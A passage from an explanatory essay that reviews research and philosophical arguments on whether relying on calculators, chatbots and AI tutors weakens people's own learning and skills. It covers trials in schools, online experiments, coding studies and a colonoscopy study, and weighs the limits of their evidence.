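People often fail to notice when a calculator is wrong, which suggests that surrender is not unique to AI. LaCour and colleagues gave 120 students an on-screen calculator that added 15% to its answers on two of six problems. One problem asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Of the students who used it, only 21% showed any suspicion, either by correcting the answer or by repeating the calculation. On a harder division problem, 7% did.

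Larger errors made users somewhat more suspicious. In a second experiment the calculator added 120%, which made the grandmother 114 years old. On that problem 61% of users showed suspicion, but only 15% did on the division. In a third experiment, students offered the chance of a $5 gift card for doing well scored better on the maths but were no more suspicious of the calculator. Shaw and Nave's incentives may have worked better because they came with feedback on every answer.

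So people were about as likely to question the rigged calculator as the rigged chatbot, which participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment overruled 20% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and LaCour and colleagues counted repeating a calculation as suspicion. People also have better grounds for trusting calculators, which are normally accurate. Still, people clearly failed to check machines' answers before chatbots existed. But they can hand over more of the thinking to a chatbot. The students with the calculator had already worked out that they should subtract 1942 from 1994, whereas a student with a chatbot needn't know that the problem involves subtraction.

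### Where the mind stops

Some philosophers doubt there is a sharp line between thinking and using a tool. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who looks things up in a notebook as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Clark's 2025 essay *Extending Minds with Generative AI* applies this view to AI, arguing that humans naturally build thinking systems out of brains and other things. On this view, testing people without their tools gives an incomplete picture of their abilities.

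But the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind partly because he trusts it automatically. Margondai and colleagues object that people shouldn't trust AI output automatically, so they think people who use a chatbot well are consulting it as they might an adviser. This is awkward for the idea of the extended mind, because a student who copies the chatbot's answer without thinking meets the condition of automatic trust better than one who checks it.

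In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) argue that creating something with AI falls between intentionally doing it oneself and extending one's mind with a tool. They call this "midtended" cognition. For example, a writer might start a sentence, let a chatbot finish it, and decide that the ending was what they meant all along. This differs from Clark and Chalmers's example of an extended mind, in which Otto, a man with Alzheimer's, relies on a notebook that contains only what he has written down.

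AI could be the same sort of thing as an abacus and still do damage. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) groups the abacus, the alarm clock and the neural network as artefacts that appear to do human cognitive labour. In Guest's scheme, a technology can enhance people's own thinking, replace it neutrally or displace it harmfully.

Appiah considers most deskilling benign in the long run, such as the loss of telegraph operators' fluency in dots and dashes. He considers erosive deskilling worse, because people lose basic capacities and gain nothing in return. Sometimes only a few people need to keep a skill, which is why the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in case satellite signals fail. Appiah worries most about constitutive deskilling, the loss of capacities that make us human, such as judgment, imagination and empathy. People use these every day,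 so a few experts can't keep them in reserve. He presents this loss as a possibility and doesn't show that it is happening.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd objects to judging thinking only by its products. In the abstract of her conference paper *From Technocentrism to Humanism*, she argues that machine learning confuses people about the value of human intelligence. Her *Beyond Technocentrism*, published in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in November 2026, develops the point from Kant's lectures on education. According to SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026), she argues that people make rational capacities their own only by exercising them. They develop judgment by giving reasons and answering criticism, and repeated practice forms their character. On this view, a machine's essay, however good, is no substitute for writing one. Nicholas Carr made the same complaint about AI in schools.

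But this argument also applies to long division. Doing it by hand exercises a rational capacity too, and hardly anyone thinks adults have a duty to keep practising it. A related Kantian argument has met a similar objection. Aylsworth and Castro argued in 2024 that students who have ChatGPT write their humanities essays violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026), Sticker objected, among other things, that this would absurdly require every student to specialise in the humanities. Aylsworth and Castro defend their position in *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026), but anyone who argues this way has to say which kinds of thinking people should keep doing for themselves.

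In the 1980s, David Pagni, an education professor in California, told the Los Angeles Times that cutting back on long division could free four weeks for "something more valuable, maybe logic, reasoning, statistics". Pupils would use calculators for the division and spend the time on reasoning that calculators couldn't do. A chatbot can do the logic and statistics too, so schools can no longer rely on the tool's limits to ensure that pupils practise them.

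## What happens to people's own abilities when they use AI?

The worry is about what people can do for themselves, so the way to test it is to take the AI away and see how they manage. Studies of work done with AI can't settle the matter, however large they are. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, sets this out with a few symbols. Let *K*₀ be how well someone does a task unaided before a period of using AI, and *K*₁ how well they do it unaided afterwards. The worry concerns the change:

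$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

The formula doesn't include the quality of the essays or code they produced in between. That quality can even be a misleading sign of learning, because practice that feels harder often produces more lasting learning. An assistant that removes the difficulty may improve people's work while reducing how much they learn.

Most trials compare *K*₁ between people who had AI and people who didn't. Random assignment makes the groups roughly equal at the start, so a gap at the end is an effect of the AI. But we can't tell from the gap alone whether the AI users got worse or just improved less.

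### Trials that took the AI away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then sat a closed-book exam with problems much like the practice ones. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with textbooks and notes, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, or an AI tutor based on the same model. The tutor had the teachers' solutions and was instructed to give hints but not answers.

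During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than students with textbooks, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, but the chatbot group scored 17% lower. The textbook group averaged only 32%, so 17% lower means 5.4 points lower, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The chatbot users didn't think they had learned any less.

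Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a crutch. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, got only about half of the practice problems right, so it might instead have taught students wrong methods. The researchers doubt this, because its reasoning errors on a practice problem made no significant difference to how far its users fell behind on the matching exam problem.

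*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone.

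That 17-point gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could get the answers from the sidebar. This removed about a quarter of the people working alone but only 3% of those with AI, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points. People who had used AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%.

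These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. One likely explanation is that people who worked alone had just had more practice. Another is that the AI users stopped trying. In the second experiment, those who had used the AI mainly for answers scored 11 points lower than on their own earlier test. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of persistence, but it could also be annoyance at losing the AI without warning. Pay didn't depend on right answers, so participants lost no money by giving up.

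Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a similar fractions experiment with 704 people in August 2026, but their assistant gave a full answer only when explicitly asked. People who had practised with it got 62% of the test problems right, compared with 65% for people without AI. The difference is not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the 6-point one. Still, fewer than 40% of its users ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they used the AI mainly to get answers.

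After each problem, some of Maier and colleagues' participants also saw how much of the work they had handed to the AI. They asked for fewer answers and did better on the test than AI users who didn't get this feedback, though only about as well as people without AI. Awarding fewer points to people who took more help had no clear benefit.

Working programmers show a similar pattern when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 of them two tasks in an unfamiliar Python library. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. In a quiz afterwards without AI, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI users weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent so long writing questions to the assistant.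 The gap in quiz scores was widest on finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, at least a quarter of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### When AI helped

Other trials found benefits. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which emphasises guiding questions, in half of their weekly lessons. Their pupils finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the trial in advance and, according to its *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching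 and learning*, used externally validated tests. The other classes did their regular classwork, so some of the gain might have come from having computers in the room.

Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the unaided scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. AI help can also improve learning without a chat. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, maths help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with about 2% without help.

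AI sometimes improves people's work without helping them learn more. Fan also describes a trial with 117 participants in which ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to how much people learned. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies, which found that generative AI made people more productive while they were using it but had no significant effect on learning.

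The good results tend to come when learners still do the thinking themselves. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people used AI to practise communicating with empathy. The AI evaluated and guided them but left the task to them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

There is some evidence that AI is safe for people who ask for explanations instead of answers. In the Turkish trial, the researchers randomly assigned classes to the tutor that gave only hints, but that tutor only prevented a loss. In most of the other evidence, people chose how to use the AI. For example, four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Those seven may have been more curious to begin with.

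Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much it can matter that people choose how to use AI. People who used the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and people who used it for hints solved 76%. But the 37 people who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% of people who were never offered it. Both groups had worked without AI, so AI can't explain the 12-point difference between them. It may be partly chance, but people who turn down help are probably keener or better at fractions, and the same could be true of people who ask for hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People who asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but people who struggle are more likely to ask.

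### AI compared with web search

If AI only continues what search engines began, people should learn about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. For *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) recruited 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning over eight days. Half used ChatGPT and half used Google with its AI summaries switched off. Only 14 of the ChatGPT users and 21 of the Google users finished. On the final test, the ChatGPT users who finished averaged 11.6 points out of 17 and the Google users averaged 12.9, but the difference was not significant.

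The ChatGPT users did clearly worse on two of the 13 questions. On one, 57% of them could interpret a nutrition label, compared with 95% of the Google users, although the two groups had been level at the start. With that many questions and so few people, a couple of gaps like this could be luck, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

The participants' diaries better show what work each tool left for them to do. Google users described browsing in 44% of their entries and checking a claim against another source in 19%. ChatGPT users described these in 9% and 3% of theirs. Nearly half of the ChatGPT entries mentioned getting something ready-made, such as a meal plan or a shopping list, compared with 6% of the Google entries. One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each nutrient a balanced meal needs and got a meal plan.

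The Google effect refers to people remembering less of what they can look up. Google users still had to choose and compare sources, but ChatGPT did much of that work too. The evidence that people learned less as a result is weak.

### Ten years of maths problems

Trials can't show what students do when no researcher is involved. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations, done by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In about 47% of them, students gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement, but nobody tested what those students had learned.

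*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year, to compare two types of problem. Word problems, such as one about a chemist's mixture, are all text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy the answer back. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to get a chatbot to do. A change in the platform or in the students would probably affect both types, whereas AI should mostly affect word problems.

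The researchers found that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. One would expect this pattern if older students have more freedom to use AI.

They then checked whether the change disappeared under supervision, using a college placement test on the same platform, which some students take at a supervised test centre and others remotely. Among unsupervised students, the time spent answering word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. Among supervised students it hardly changed, so students in general hadn't become quicker at word problems.

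The researchers then checked whether students knew less, using 6,698 supervised answers to the one question in 30 that is chosen at random. Most of the test's questions are adapted to the student, which would distort the comparison. Over eleven quarters, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with an interval from 2% to 44%. If 60% of students used to get a question right, a 25% fall in the odds would reduce that to 53%.

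Among unsupervised students, the odds instead rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains the whole pattern.

They are probably right about study time and the unsupervised scores, but it is less certain that AI caused the fall in supervised scores. Students who use AI during a test will score higher however much they have learned, so the rise in unsupervised scores and the fall in supervised scores could have separate causes. For instance, many of the students tested in 2024 and 2025 had missed school during the pandemic. If that harmed their reading more than their grasp of graphs, supervised scores on word problems would have fallen even without AI.

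The researchers also never observed anyone using AI. The study times and the test answers came from different groups of students, so we can't tell from the data whether the students who rushed were the ones who later got questions wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there.

### Skills people already have

Nearly all of this evidence is about people learning something. Much less of it is about whether AI erodes skills people already have. The best-known case is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. According to Maier and colleagues, experienced doctors who had used AI for months detected fewer adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) when they worked without AI.

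This study comes closest to showing the deskilling that people fear, because it measured the unaided performance of doctors who already had the skill. That skill also matters far more than doing well on a fractions quiz. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show whether the doctors' performance would recover after a few weeks of working without AI.

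The MIT study "Your Brain on ChatGPT" is weaker evidence of decline (summarised in Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*). Over four months, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions, using a chatbot, a search engine or neither. The chatbot users were worse at recalling quotations straight afterwards, and their brain recordings showed weaker connectivity during the task. But people who hand over most of an essay will do less mental work on it, and that doesn't mean they have lost the ability to write one. Only 18 of the 54 took part in a later session in which they switched conditions.

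Two surveys from 2025 can't show that using AI weakens people's abilities either. Michael Gerlich found that heavier AI users did worse on measures of critical thinking, but people who find critical thinking hard may be more inclined to use AI. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, many of whom reported putting in less effort when using AI. The tools are meant to reduce effort, and the survey didn't test what the workers could do without them.

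### Time frame and direction

Orben's checklist covers the use, the people, the time frame, the size of the effect and the direction of cause. The trials do far better than Preston's radio study on most of these points. They test a specific use, such as practising fractions with a chatbot that gives answers, and measure the size of the effect. Random assignment also settles the direction of cause for access to AI, but not for how people choose to use it.

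This evidence is weakest on how long the effects last. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, and the Turkish students sat their exam in the same session as their practice. The longest delay in these trials was in one by André Barcaui, which Fan describes. In that trial of 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. So the loss can last for weeks, at least when people don't know a test is coming. The ALEKS records cover years, but they don't follow the same students from study to test.

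None of these trials followed people through a year or more of daily use. They also tested particular skills rather than general thinking ability, so they can't show whether people who learn less about fractions or Python become worse at reasoning about anything else. The negative results are more consistent with people failing to learn a skill than with people losing one they already had.

Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support a claim about the whole population in either direction. She proposes linking consenting users' chat records to tests they later take without AI, while randomly varying whether the assistant gives them answers, hints or feedback. Specialised tutoring programs already link what learners do to what they learn, but Fan found no study that had done this on a meaningful scale for the general chatbots most students use.
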